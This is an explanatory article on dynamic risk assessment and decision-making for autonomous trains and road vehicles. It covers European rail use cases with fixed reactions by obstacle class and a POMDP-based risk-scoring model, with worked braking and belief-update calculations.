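# Dynamic risk assessment and decision-making in autonomous trains and road vehicles

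## From detecting an obstacle to acting on it

Dynamic risk assessment means estimating risk repeatedly during operation, from current sensor data, instead of once at design time from assumed conditions. Autonomous trains and road vehicles need it in some form because they have no driver to see someone near the rails or the kerb and judge whether to slow down. Software has to make that judgement for every person, animal, object and vehicle in range, and update it as the scene changes. The result then has to reach the *decision layer*, which chooses whether to hold speed, sound the horn, brake or, in a car, change path.

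Chelouati, Boussif and colleagues (2025), in *A POMDP-based approach for obstacle avoidance in autonomous trains*, note that engineers already use the technique for collision avoidance on aircraft and on ships in congested waters. For trains, they describe a sequence of perception, understanding, prediction, decision-making and execution, and they include risk evaluation in decision-making. Other designs compute risk in a separate step, before any manoeuvre is considered. Engineers disagree about whether that separation is possible.

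### A person beside the track

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch field trial of a passenger train that the operator NS refitted to drive itself between Hengelo and Enschede. Between June and September 2025, the train completed 49 autonomous runs, covering about 392 km, with a safety driver but no passengers on board. In separate static tests at Amersfoort, the team checked how the system responded to a person standing on or near the track.

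Suppose someone is standing two metres from the nearest rail, 60 m ahead of such a train. Cameras and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) first detect a shape, and a trained model labels it a person. In good daylight, the Dutch system consistently recognised people at about 50–70 m, and trains and buffer stops at about 70–90 m. The stereo camera's distance error stayed below roughly 10% up to 100 m, so a reading of 60 m could mean a true distance of about 54 to 66 m.

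The next step is to predict where the person will go. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, they could reach the rail in about a second and a half, or they could keep standing there until the train has passed. Tracking them over several camera frames reduces this uncertainty a little. Autoware, an open-source driving system for road vehicles, divides the work into detection, tracking and prediction. It also keeps a map of blind spots, since an undetected pedestrian may step out of one.

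Risk assessment combines the forecast with the train's own motion to estimate how likely the person and the train are to be in the same place at the same time, and how bad a collision would be. The decision layer then selects a response. In the Amersfoort tests, the response was to slow down for a person in what the designers call the protection zone and to stop for a person on or very near the track. During execution, the train slows at whatever rate the wheels, rails and brakes allow. The person may have moved by then, and the process repeats with new camera frames.

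The links are the same when a car approaches a pedestrian on the kerb. The decision layer has more options because a car can steer, but it must also account for many more road users.

### Probability and severity

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas in everyday speech the word often means just the chance that something goes wrong. The engineers' definition is one of two root definitions in international standards, according to a session programme from DATE, a conference on electronic design. The other, much looser, is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The European Union's rail safety regulation (2013) uses a close variant of the engineers' definition: the frequency of accidents and incidents that result in harm, together with the degree of severity of that harm. The change from probability to frequency matters because a frequency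 describes a railway over years of operation, but a train approaching one person needs a probability for the next few seconds.

For a single obstacle, the definition comes down to a sum over the collisions that could happen:

risk = Σ (probability of collision *i*) × (severity of collision *i*)

For road vehicles, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, also define risk as expected severity. They replace the sum with an integral over every relative position, heading and speed at which the two vehicles would overlap. Severity in their model depends on both speeds, the angle between the vehicles and which parts collide, so a front-to-side collision can differ in severity from a front-to-rear one. If every collision were equally severe, only the collision probability would need to be computed.

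Braking usually makes an unavoidable collision less severe, so the risk estimate should include severity as well as probability. A vehicle that brakes at a rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from *v* to √(*v*² − 2*ad*). A car at 50 km/h that starts braking at 7 m/s² with only 10 m left will hit the obstacle at about 26 km/h, having lost nearly three quarters of its kinetic energy. The probability of collision is 1 whether or not the car brakes, so an estimate based on probability alone would not favour braking. The effect is weak for a train. At 80 km/h, with 60 m left and a braking rate of 0.7 m/s², a train still hits the obstacle at about 73 km/h.

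Railway engineers usually grade severity in classes. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava et al., 2025), which covers automatic train operation (ATO), uses four: insignificant (a minor injury is possible), marginal (severe injuries are possible but nobody dies), critical (at least one death among a very small number of people) and catastrophic (multiple deaths). Striking the person beside the track would be critical. Collisions that involve passenger trains count as catastrophic, so the severity of hitting an obstacle depends partly on who is aboard. Because these classes are ranks, engineers cannot multiply them by a probability to get a single risk figure. They would first have to decide how many times worse "catastrophic" is than "critical", and they cannot get that number from sensor data.

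### Design time and running time

The older approach is to assess risk before the vehicle enters service. Foreste and colleagues describe how this is done for a driverless train. For each output of each onboard function, analysts consider what would happen if it were missing, early, late, wrong or present when it should not be. They trace each failure to the accident it could cause, assign a severity class, and use that class to set how often the function may fail. For critical accidents the starting limit is one failure in ten million hours, which external safeguards can relax.

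Such an analysis contains no information about the person now standing at the trackside. When its result depends on circumstances, analysts have to assume bad ones. In *SINADRA*, a proposal for monitoring risk in autonomous road vehicles, Reich and Trapp (2020) argue that these worst-case assumptions keep the vehicles from using their full performance, and that assessing risk at runtime would recover some of it.

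Suppose, for illustration, that wet leaves halve a train's braking rate from 0.7 to 0.35 m/s², doubling its stopping distance. A rule fixed at design time has to assume the longer distance even on dry days, while a system that measures the grip of the rails needs to assume it only when the rails are slippery. Safety then depends on measuring the grip correctly, so engineers still have to establish at design time how often the estimator may be wrong.

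### What a risk profile contains

We can call the estimates that a system keeps about one obstacle the obstacle's *risk profile*. The table gives a working list of its fields, with invented values in the last column for the person in the example and a train at 80 km/h.

| Field | What it is for | Person beside the track |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Indicates how the obstacle may move and how vulnerable it is | Person, 90% confidence |
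| Position relative to the path | Shows whether there is a conflict at all | 60 m ahead, 2 m to the left of the nearest rail |
| Speed | Gives the time until the paths could meet | Standing still |
| Predicted movement | Covers what may happen before the vehicle arrives | Probably stays; may step towards the rail |
| Collision probability over time | Shows how urgent a reaction is | Low for the first second, higher after that |
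| Severity | Shows how drastic a reaction is worth its cost | At least one death |
| Uncertainty | Sets how much margin to add | Distance correct to within 6 m |
| Age of the data | Shows whether the other fields still hold | 0.3 s, in which the train covers about 7 m |

The response to an obstacle depends heavily on its position relative to the vehicle's path. For a train, the path is the *ego track*, the track it is on or has been routed onto, and a sideways error of a metre or two can cause a bystander to be treated as an emergency. Most false alarms in the Dutch trial were of this kind. Braakman and colleagues mention false alarms for people behind the safety line on a platform and for trains on the adjacent track in a curve.

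No standard defines this list. The nearest equivalents are road-vehicle standards for transmitting sensor detections, which cover roughly the first half of the table. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), numbered ISO 23150, lists the signals that a sensor may send to the fusion unit, which merges sensor data. They include the probability that an object exists, its class with a confidence value, its position, velocity and acceleration with their errors, and the pose of a person, but not collision probability or severity. A reorganised series replaced that standard in June 2026. Its object-level part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), also covers object data sent from sensors to the fusion unit or the driving functions.

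The European standards body ETSI has a message format that vehicles and roadside units can use to share what they have detected. ETSI (2023) requires a position for each object, allows velocity, acceleration and class, and attaches a 95% confidence value to every figure about motion. It also separates how long the sender has known about the object from how old the measurement is. A roadside camera may have followed a pedestrian for ten seconds and still send a position that is half a second out of date. The format also has room for an "object perception quality" score, but this rates the observation rather than the danger, so a pedestrian in plain view directly in front of a car would score well.

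The standards may stop at class, position and velocity because these describe the obstacle, and any receiver can use them. Collision probability and severity depend on the receiving vehicle's path and speed, so a sensor that does not know the planned path cannot calculate them. Autoware divides the work similarly. Its perception component gives the planner a set of predicted objects with their class and shape, along with a point cloud for obstacles in general.

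Deciding how to act also requires more than an obstacle's profile. Chelouati and colleagues describe a train's situation with five variables: the obstacle's distance, relative speed and type, the condition of the track, and the state of the brakes. Foreste and colleagues reach a related conclusion about safety functions. A single function may need one module to detect a hazard and another to react to it, and they find that the two "cannot be easily functionally split".

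### Why trains and cars differ

Setting the final speed in the earlier formula to zero gives a stopping distance of *v*²/(2*a*) metres for a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² therefore needs about 1,410 m to stop from 160 km/h and about 350 m from 80 km/h. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h. Both braking rates are assumptions, and the distances leave out reaction time. One second of delay adds 44 m, or about 3%, to the train's stopping distance from 160 km/h, but it adds 14 m to the car's, roughly doubling it. Fast computation therefore matters a great deal for a car in town, while a fast train gains far more from detecting obstacles from further away than from computing faster.

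The Dutch system detected people at 50–70 m, which is very short compared with these figures. At the assumed braking rate, a train can stop within 50 m from about 30 km/h and within 70 m from about 36 km/h. From 125 km/h, the line speed between Hengelo and Enschede, it would need about 860 m. A system with this range can protect people in yards and on slow approaches to platforms, but at line speed it can only sound the horn and slightly reduce the impact. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) calls obstacle detection for rail underdeveloped compared with that for cars. Besides range, it cites fallen trees and rocks, hazards that are uncommon in the road datasets on which developers train their models.

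Trains can run at such speeds because the signalling system reserves the track ahead for them. *Automatic train protection* (ATP), an independent system, enforces the reservation by braking a train that exceeds its permitted speed or passes the end of its permitted track. Foreste and colleagues treat ATP as controlling both hazards completely, provided that its input data are correct. But ATP has no sensor for people. Someone who climbs over a fence onto a reserved track changes neither the speed limit nor the point up to which the train may run, so the train keeps its permission to proceed. Obstacle detection on a train is thus mainly a search for things that should not be on the track, and the train has few possible responses because it cannot steer around them.

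A car has no reserved track and no equivalent of ATP as a backup. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers are entitled to be near its path, and at any moment most of them pose no danger. The car can swerve as well as brake, but swerving away from a pedestrian may put it in the path of an oncoming van. The danger from one road user therefore depends on how the car responds to another. This is mostly not a problem for trains, because they cannot steer around obstacles.

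### Grades of Automation

Railways use a scale called the Grades of Automation (GoA) to describe how much of the driver's work a system has taken over. The descriptions here follow Foreste and colleagues.

| Grade | Who or what drives | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver, with ATP as protection | Driver in the cab |
| GoA2 | The system drives and stops the train; the driver starts it and checks that the track ahead is clear | Driver in the cab |
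| GoA3 | The system, including departure | An attendant, who may work the doors and can take control in an emergency |
| GoA4 | The system, in all situations | Nobody competent to operate the train |

Some versions of the scale begin lower. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes a GoA0, at which the driver performs every function.

For obstacle detection, the step from GoA2 to GoA3 matters most, because up to GoA2 a person in the cab watches the track. In *RailGoerl24*, a set of annotated camera images of people on and around railway tracks, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) describe that task as predicting collisions and acting on them, and consider it the hardest part of the driver's job to automate. Driverless metros such as Nuremberg's need no onboard detection of people because they run in tunnels and other mostly enclosed spaces. Open main lines, however, have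 level crossings and long stretches without a fence. The Dutch train ran on such a line with GoA4 functions, but it carried a safety driver, so it was not unattended in practice.

Engineers have linked risk assessment to decisions in four main ways. Some attach a fixed reaction to each class of obstacle, and others compute a continuous risk score. A third group computes a separate risk for each candidate trajectory, which is a planned path with a speed at each point. A fourth builds systems that pass on no explicit risk estimate. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can estimate risk before choosing an action, whether the estimates are reliable enough to act on, and whether regulators can certify the resulting system and operators can make it work in service.

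## Fixed reactions by obstacle class in European rail

One way to connect risk assessment with decisions is to fix in advance how a train should react to each kind of obstacle. The system then only has to recognise the obstacle and apply the matching reaction. Two EU-funded research projects have designed main-line trains for GoA3 and GoA4 largely on this principle. X2Rail-4 (2019–2023) produced the architecture, and its successor R2DATO (2022–2026) worked out how the train should behave in particular situations.

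*Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2023), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, describes 21 situations, each as a series of steps. Railway operators, infrastructure managers and manufacturers wrote the descriptions together. They wanted the train to react to obstacles as a human driver would, so that it could join existing traffic with as little change as possible.

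### Who decides and who brakes

The design divides the driver's work among three onboard modules and leaves ATP as an independent safeguard.

| Module | Task | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Replaces the driver's eyes | Location, size and, where possible, type of each object, to the processing module |
| Automatic Processing Module | Replaces the judgement of the driver and the attendant in an incident | Stopping points and brake requests to ATP, speed reductions to the driving module, horn commands, reports to the trackside |
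| Automatic Driving Module | Controls traction and brakes to keep to the timetable and stop at the right place | Traction and braking commands to the train |
| ATP | Enforces the speed limit and the end of the permitted track | Brake commands if the train breaks either limit |

A fourth module, the repository, fetches route and infrastructure data from the trackside and reports incidents back. The driving module already exists on GoA2 trains. The processing module is new and handles decisions about obstacles.

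The link between the processing module and ATP is the most distinctive part of the design. Under ETCS, the standard European form of ATP, a train holds a *movement authority*, which is permission to run as far as a given point, called the *end of authority*. To stop a train for an obstacle, the processing module sends ATP an additional, nearer point, the *obstacle end of authority*. ATP then supervises that point until the processing module clears it. Europe's Rail's *ATO GoA3/4 Specifications review documentation* (2024) lists this supervision among the design's requirements for ATP. ATP does not have to identify the type of obstacle, because the message specifies where to stop the train.

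A train running at 80 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s², as in the earlier examples, needs about 350 m to stop. If the obstacle is 500 m away, the train can continue for nearly 150 m before it has to brake, so ATP does not intervene yet. If the obstacle is 380 m away and its position is uncertain by 50 m, the safe stopping point is only 330 m ahead. Normal braking cannot stop the train in that distance, so ATP applies the emergency brake, even though normal braking would be enough if the measured position is correct.

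In its specification review, Europe's Rail describes a trade-off between two ways of braking for an obstacle. An obstacle end of authority avoids braking earlier than necessary, but a large position uncertainty can trigger the emergency brake at once. Alternatively, the processing or driving module can request the service brake directly. A false alarm would then cause a gentler stop, but the train might stop too early, and several systems would have access to the brakes.

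ATP must also handle failures of the new modules. If it loses contact with the processing module, or if perception fails while the train is moving, it must apply the service or emergency brake, whichever the operator has configured.

### Reflexive and evaluated reactions

Foreste and colleagues list two separate functions of the processing module for incidents, one that defines a "reflexive" reaction and one that defines an "evaluated" reaction, but they do not define the difference. The names suggest that a reflexive reaction follows immediately from the type of incident, as when a driver brakes on seeing someone on the track, while an evaluated reaction first requires a judgement about the circumstances.

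On that reading, the reaction to a person is mostly reflexive, because the train always tries to stop. The reaction to an animal or a rock is evaluated, because it depends on how bad a collision would be. This is only an interpretation, because Braakman and colleagues list both functions as part of the Dutch train's collision avoidance system but do not say which behaviours belong to which function.

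### When an object counts as an obstacle

Many objects near a railway need no reaction, so the system must first separate *obstacles* from other *objects*. The R2DATO use cases define an obstacle as an object that poses a risk to the train, its passengers or its freight. This depends on the object's location as well as its type. A car is just an object when it is waiting at a closed level crossing or is on a road parallel to the line. It is an obstacle when it is on the rails, and a potential obstacle when it is close to the track where there is no road.

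The working group found no generally accepted definition of the size, volume or speed that makes something an obstacle. It provisionally proposed a projected area of about 50 cm by 50 cm on the ego track, but noted that some common hazards, such as a fallen tree, do not fit this description well.

An obstacle can be *passable* or *impassable*. A bird flying across the track or an animal already leaving it could count as passable, since it will probably be gone when the train arrives. Passability is therefore partly a prediction about movement, although the design presents it as a category. The group left the remaining criteria open.

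These distinctions depend on knowing the ego track, which the system works out from route data, a digital map, the train's position and camera images. If it selects the wrong branch at a set of points, it may stop for someone beside another line or overlook someone on its own track. The X2Rail-4 specification therefore recommends GoA3 and GoA4 for lines with modern interlocking, the equipment that sets and locks routes, and calls for special measures wherever the route is ambiguous.

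### A person, a cow and a rock

The use case "React to obstacle" begins once the system has classified something as an obstacle and the train is moving. (A stationary train simply must not depart.) In simplified form, the processing module follows these steps:

1. Determine whether the obstacle is alive or under human control. If it is, sound the horn according to local rules.
2. If it is a human, predict where the collision would occur and send ATP an obstacle end of authority before that point. Repeat until the train has stopped or passed the point.
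3. If it is not a human, decide whether it needs a reaction at all. If not, remove it from the list of obstacles and continue.
4. If it does, predict whether a collision would have serious consequences. If so, send an obstacle end of authority and keep checking until the train has stopped or passed the point.
5. If the consequences would not be serious, keep below 50 km/h until the train has passed the point. This step is optional.
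6. After passing a non-human obstacle, check for a collision and test the train's sensors, then resume normal speed or stop.
7. If the train has stopped, report its position and the reason to the control centre.

If a person is walking along the track towards the train, 500 m ahead, the train sounds its horn and the processing module sends ATP a stopping point. At 80 km/h the train takes about 38 seconds to stop, including the time before it has to brake. At 1.4 m/s, the person comes more than 50 m closer in that time. The first stopping point would therefore be too far ahead, so the module has to predict the collision point again on each pass through the loop.

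If the person leaves the track, the processing module can remove the obstacle end of authority automatically, or it can wait for the infrastructure manager's staff to confirm that the track is clear. If the train has already stopped, its ETCS equipment then requests a new movement authority. If the train hits the person, it makes an emergency stop, reports the time and place, and informs the passengers. The same strict treatment applies to cars and buses because people may be inside.

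The train sounds its horn for a cow because the animal is alive, then reacts according to the predicted consequences of a collision. Hitting a large animal can damage a train badly, so the train would probably stop for a cow but might not for a small animal. Unlike the steps for people, the steps for non-human obstacles do not include predicting the collision point again. A cow can also walk along the track, so an engineer building the system would need to add this prediction.

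The train does not sound its horn for a rock. The consequences of hitting one are hard to predict because size is a poor guide. The working group warns that even a small piece of stone or metal may derail a train. This warning conflicts with the group's provisional size rule, under which a rock 30 cm across would not count as an obstacle, so these steps would never apply to it.

The optional 50 km/h rule saves time when the train can safely pass or strike the obstacle. At the assumed braking rate, slowing from 80 to 50 km/h takes about 215 m, compared with 350 m for a full stop. This slowdown removes about 61% of the train's kinetic energy. The operator can omit the rule or set a different speed.

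The fixed reactions therefore still depend on risk assessment. For people, the designers made the assessment in advance by treating every possible collision as unacceptable. For animals and things, the system must estimate severity while the train is moving, and the use case does not specify how. The group left the exact parameters and conditions for later work.

### Four cases for wandering animals

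A separate use case covers livestock, wild animals and other objects on or near the track. It has four sub-cases.

| Sub-case | Situation | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | On the ego track and too close for normal braking | Emergency brake through ATP |
| B | On or beside the ego track, far enough away to avoid a collision by braking, and passable at low speed | Slow down, try to scare the animals away, and stay slow until the whole train has passed |
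| C | On or beside another track | Continue and report |
| D | No danger to the train | Continue and report |

Sub-case D includes animals outside the tracks. The use case also lists, with a question mark, animals that the rules allow a train to run over to avoid a delay. Deciding whether to run over an animal means deciding what harm is acceptable, and the use case lets each country choose the reaction.

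The table has no entry for a herd that blocks the ego track far ahead. Sub-case A does not apply because the train has room to brake normally, nor does sub-case B, because the train cannot pass. "React to obstacle" would fill the gap with an obstacle end of authority, but the summary of the animal use case prescribes an emergency stop for any impassable obstacle, without mentioning distance. Engineers would have to reconcile the two before programming the reaction, because the choice affects how hard a train with standing passengers brakes.

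### Other trains

The design relies mainly on signalling and movement authorities to keep trains apart, so the perception module mainly has to recognise when a train is on the next track rather than the ego track.

Trains also share information about obstacles through the trackside. After a train detects wandering animals, its processing module reports them to the trackside automation system and the incident management system. The trackside system may then warn other trains in the area, and those trains may slow down, but both steps are optional.

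Trackside equipment may also detect people on the line before any train can. In that use case, the trackside system or its staff can halt traffic, cut traction power, impose a speed limit, or require trains to run slowly enough to stop within the visible distance ahead. Equipped trains receive the instruction automatically, and staff notify the drivers of the others. This could protect someone whom an approaching train would detect too late to stop.

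### The case for fixed reactions

The main advantage of this design is that the people responsible for a railway can understand and check it. The reactions follow drivers' existing rules, which operators and regulators know, and can still differ between countries. Machine learning may be necessary to recognise a person in a camera image, but a fixed procedure determines what happens next. After an accident, investigators can look up how the system classified the obstacle, which branch it followed and which command it sent. An operator that disagrees with a reaction can change that rule without retraining a model.

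The design also leaves final enforcement of a stop to ATP, a proven system. The driving module can stay simple because it does not need to interpret obstacles. The safety case is still incomplete, partly because Foreste and colleagues found that some driving functions need a higher SIL than the designers assumed.

However, existing ATP does not accept an obstacle as an end of authority, so the X2Rail-4 designers would have to change the ETCS specification. The permits for the Dutch trial did not allow changes to the onboard ETCS computer. Braakman and colleagues describe an adapter that combined obstacles with the limits from lineside signals and sent the nearest stopping point to the automatic driving system. The adapter also supervised braking and could request the brakes directly from the train's control system. The trial therefore tested treating an obstacle as a stopping point, but did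 not test whether ATP could enforce it.

The Dutch team also simplified the reactions. Perception sent each object's type, three-dimensional position and tracking number to the processing module, which then selected the nearest object in three zones. An object between the rails or within 0.5 m of the track produced a stopping point, and one up to 1.5 m away produced a temporary speed limit. The person in the earlier example, two metres from the nearest rail, would be just outside all three zones and cause no reaction until they moved closer.

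In this version, the decision to stop or slow down depends on an object's position rather than its class. The class matters for other purposes. For example, a train may need to stop in front of another train to couple to it, and stopping at a buffer stop can mean that the train has completed its journey.

To guard against measurement errors, the processing module corrects distances for delay, treats objects as somewhat closer than measured, and keeps a stopping point for a while after the object disappears. The module requests full service braking if an obstacle comes within 15 m. The team tested the reaction with a mannequin on the track at Enschede, where the local speed was 20 km/h. At the assumed braking rate, a train stops from that speed in about 22 m, well within the range at which the system detected people, but the test provides little evidence about main-line speeds.

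### The crouched person

All the reactions depend on the system classifying the obstacle correctly. Europe's Rail notes in the obstacle use case that an algorithm may mistake a crouched human for an object or an animal.

If the system mistakes a person for a rock, the train does not sound its horn, so the person loses a warning that might have made them move. The processing module then assesses whether a collision would have serious consequences. The definition of an obstacle refers to risk to the train, its passengers and its freight, and the use case lists injuries only among passengers. By these criteria, hitting a soft object of modest size may not count as serious. If the operator has adopted the optional rule, the train could then continue towards the person at just under 50 km/h.

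The written steps also never return to the original classification. The loop for people goes back to predicting the collision point, and the loop for other obstacles goes back to sending the stopping point. Perception would presumably keep updating its estimate, and the person may become easier to recognise as the train approaches. The design needs an explicit rule for moving an obstacle from one branch to the other when its estimated class changes.

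As a remedy, the working group suggests a default reaction or a simple rule, such as reacting restrictively to anything above a certain size. The train would then stop for a large unidentified shape without first establishing that it is a person. This is a sensible precaution, but its value depends on the size threshold, which the group does not specify. A crouching child might be about 40 cm wide and 60 cm high, slightly smaller in area than the provisional 50 cm by 50 cm obstacle. A threshold low enough to include that child would also include nearly everything that counts as an obstacle, so the train would stop for most animals and objects and seldom use the gentler reactions.

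A higher size threshold would cause fewer unnecessary stops but leave some people unprotected. A risk estimate would involve the same trade-off. The working group asked R2DATO's safety analysts to examine cases in which the system misjudges an obstacle's type or distance, because the outcome depends heavily on both.

### Later versions of the specification

The design has continued to change since the group wrote these use cases in 2023. The group based them on version 0.3 of the X2Rail-4 system specification. Foreste and colleagues based their safety analysis on version 1.0.0, which resolved only some of the safety issues that X2Rail-4's analysts had raised. According to Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026), the team preparing trials on a regional line used version 1.1.0 as its official reference and proposed interim solutions where the specification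 was missing or incomplete. The Dutch train kept as closely as possible to version 1.1.1, which Braakman and colleagues describe as the latest agreed at European level.

A later version, 1.2.0, appears as Annex 3 to R2DATO's architecture report, D6.2. Foreste and colleagues list it as an input document but do not describe how it differs from earlier versions. It is unclear from these accounts whether it changes the obstacle reactions or adds a rule for the crouched person.

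The design is not yet an agreed European standard. The EU's railway agency (ERA, 2024) describes its operational requirements for automatic train operation as commonly agreed for GoA1 and GoA2. It includes those for GoA3 and GoA4 for information only, while work continues on automating the driver's functions and defining the architecture.

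## Risk scored continuously for trains

A fixed procedure has to classify an obstacle before the train can react, so if the system mistakes a person for a rock, the train responds as it would to a rock. Alternatively, the system can assign a probability to each possibility, take account of the rails and brakes, and choose the action with the best expected result. It then updates its estimate of the risk with every new observation.

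In *A Risk-Based Decision-Making Process for Autonomous Trains Using POMDP*, Chelouati, Boussif and two colleagues (2024) proposed a system that continuously estimates the probability and severity of a collision with an obstacle and acts to keep the risk at an acceptable level. According to ESTAS (2024), a transport safety laboratory at Université Gustave Eiffel in France, the method came out of Mohammed Chelouati's doctoral thesis there. In 2025 the same four researchers published a larger model, including its states, weights and rewards.

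### The parts of a POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model for choosing actions in sequence when a system can only infer the true state from noisy observations. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The model has seven parts.

| Part | Meaning | Example for a train |
|---|---|---|
| States *S* | Every situation that the model distinguishes | Obstacle close, rails slippery, brakes sound |
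| Actions *A* | The available responses | Hold speed or brake |
| Observations *O* | The possible sensor readings | "Obstacle close", which may be wrong |
| Transition function *T* | The probability that an action turns one state into another | The chance that an obstacle is still close after a second of braking |
| Observation function *Z* | The probability of each reading in each true state | Detection and false-alarm rates |
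| Reward function *R* | Points gained or lost for an action in a state | A penalty for failing to brake |
| Discount factor *γ* | The weight of later rewards compared with immediate ones | At *γ* = 0.9, a penalty of 100 ten steps away counts as about 35 |

Since the system cannot observe the state directly, it keeps a *belief*, a probability for every possible state. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it computes a new belief *b′* from the old belief *b*:

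*b′*(*s′*) = *η* · *Z*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) · Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *b*(*s*)

The sum over all the old states *s* updates the belief to account for whatever may have happened since the last observation. Multiplying by *Z* raises the probability of states in which the new reading is likely. The constant *η* rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A *policy* assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Zhitnikov and Indelman's *Simplified Risk-aware Decision Making with Belief-dependent Rewards in Partially Observable Domains* describes the classical version, in which the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the individual states, weighted by their probabilities. A small chance of a very bad state can therefore determine the action only if the penalty for that state is large enough.

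Computing the exact best policy is infeasible for large models. Chelouati and colleagues point to approximate methods such as point-based value iteration, which computes the best action for a sample of beliefs and extends the results to the beliefs in between.

Getting the probabilities is often harder. *POMDP Inference and Robust Solution via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which applies the technique to railway maintenance, cites the lack of a suitable model as a main reason POMDPs are not more common in practice. Engineers seldom know the transition and observation probabilities, so the method infers them from data. Inferring them is easier for track maintenance, where measurements accumulate for years, than for people in front of trains.

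### Updating a belief

Suppose a system starts with a probability of 0.1 that a person is on the track ahead. Its detector reports a person in 90% of the frames that contain one and in 5% of the frames that do not. If it now reports a person, the new probability is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

If the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame, the same calculation raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.97 after a second detection, or lowers it to 0.17 if the detector detects nothing in the second frame. Each detection multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so two detections raise them from 1:9 to 2:1 and then to 36:1.

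The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, which is closer to what a train meets on most of its journey, one detection raises the probability to only about 0.2%, two raise it to 3%, and four are needed to pass 90%. With a braking threshold of 3%, the train will brake for many shadows, but a threshold of 90% delays braking until there have been four independent detections.

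Independence between frames is a strong assumption for a camera. If a signal post looks like a person in one frame, it will probably look like a person in the next, a tenth of a second later. Suppose a false alarm repeats with probability 0.5 and a correct detection with probability 0.95. The second detection then raises the belief that a person is present only from 0.67 to 0.79. If the errors repeat perfectly, the second detection adds nothing. A system that assumes independence will become very confident that a signal post is a person.

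The calculation also leaves out movement. If there is a 20% chance that a person on the track leaves it between frames and a 2% chance that someone steps onto it, the belief falls from 0.67 to 0.54 before the second frame arrives. A detection then raises it to 0.95 instead of 0.97. The difference is small here because both frames produce a detection, but the same step lets the belief fade when an obstacle disappears behind a bridge pier.

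### The 2025 model

Chelouati and colleagues describe each situation with five variables and give every level a number.

| Variable | Levels |
|---|---|
| Distance *α* | Far (0), medium (1), close (2), critical (3) |
| Relative speed *β* | Moving away (0), stable or approaching slowly (1), approaching quickly (2) |
| Obstacle type *φ* | Static object (0), dynamic object (1), another train (2) |
| Track condition *ψ* | Normal (0), slippery (1) |
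| Brake status *ω* | Normal (0), degraded (1) |

This makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible states. The three actions are holding speed, service braking and emergency braking. The paper's conclusion also mentions acceleration, but that is not one of the actions. The model does not include a horn.

The model calculates transitions using ordinary kinematics. The chosen action sets the train's deceleration, and the distance to the obstacle shrinks by the closing speed multiplied by the time step. The model accounts for unpredictable movement only by varying a dynamic object's speed at random. Slippery track can degrade the brakes from one step to the next.

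Some of the printed equations would have to be corrected before anyone could program them. The distance equation subtracts the closing speed, which works in metres. In the coded levels, however, a larger number means a nearer obstacle, so the subtraction would move the obstacle further away. The equation for relative speed leaves the value for a static object unchanged even while the train brakes. It also numbers the obstacle types from 1 to 3, while the state definition numbers them from 0 to 2. The simulation presumably handles these correctly, but the paper does not include the code.

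The model gives each observed variable its own probability of a wrong reading, but the paper doesn't report these probabilities. If each of the five readings had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all five would be right in about 77% of steps.

The model then turns each state into a score:

*ρ* = 3*α* + 2*β* + 2*φ* + *ψ* + 2*ω*

The score runs from 0 to 20, and the model sorts it into four risk levels. The rewards depend on the level and the action.

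| Risk level | Score | Hold speed | Service braking | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–7 | 0 | No value printed | No value printed |
| Moderate | 8–11 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| High | 12–15 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Critical | 16–20 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The zeros in the last three rows are an inference, since the paper prints only the penalties there.

The "Moderate" row looks like a misprint. It penalises everything except emergency braking, so the train would brake as hard as possible at moderate risk, less hard at high risk and hard again at critical risk. This does not fit Chelouati and colleagues' stated aim of penalising inaction more heavily as risk grows. They may have meant to require service braking at moderate risk, or only to discourage emergency braking. The second version would let a train hold its speed towards an obstacle at that level. The abstract of the 2024 paper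 does not show which they intended.

### A person, a rock and another train

The model has no class for people. A person and a cow are both dynamic objects, and someone lying motionless might count as a static one. The next table shows three obstacles as a train approaches quickly on dry rails with brakes in good condition.

| Obstacle | Far | Medium | Close | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static object | 4, Low | 7, Low | 10, Moderate | 13, High |
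| Person or animal | 6, Low | 9, Moderate | 12, High | 15, High |
| Another train | 8, Moderate | 11, Moderate | 14, High | 17, Critical |

At critical distance, the person scores 9 + 4 + 2 = 15, one point short of "Critical". Service braking then has the highest printed reward, and emergency braking incurs a 20-point penalty, the same as not braking at all. Another train in the same place scores 17, for which emergency braking has the highest reward.

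It is hard to see why a railway would use its gentler brake for a person at the closest distance the model recognises. Emergency braking can throw standing passengers off their feet, but that is equally a reason to avoid it when the obstacle is a train. In the European use cases, by contrast, the train always tries to stop for a person.

Of the 144 states, 43 are Low, 47 Moderate, 39 High and 15 Critical. Ten of the Critical states involve another train, four a dynamic object and one a static object. All four with a dynamic object also involve slippery rails, degraded brakes or both, so a person on a dry track in front of a train with working brakes is never rated Critical, however close they are.

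Giving people the same type value as trains would remove this particular problem, because the person would then score 17. Chelouati and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement of each variable's importance, ranking distance first, and note that the weights could come from historical data or expert judgement. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) asked 33 train drivers to rate collision risk from images, and ratings like these could be a starting point.

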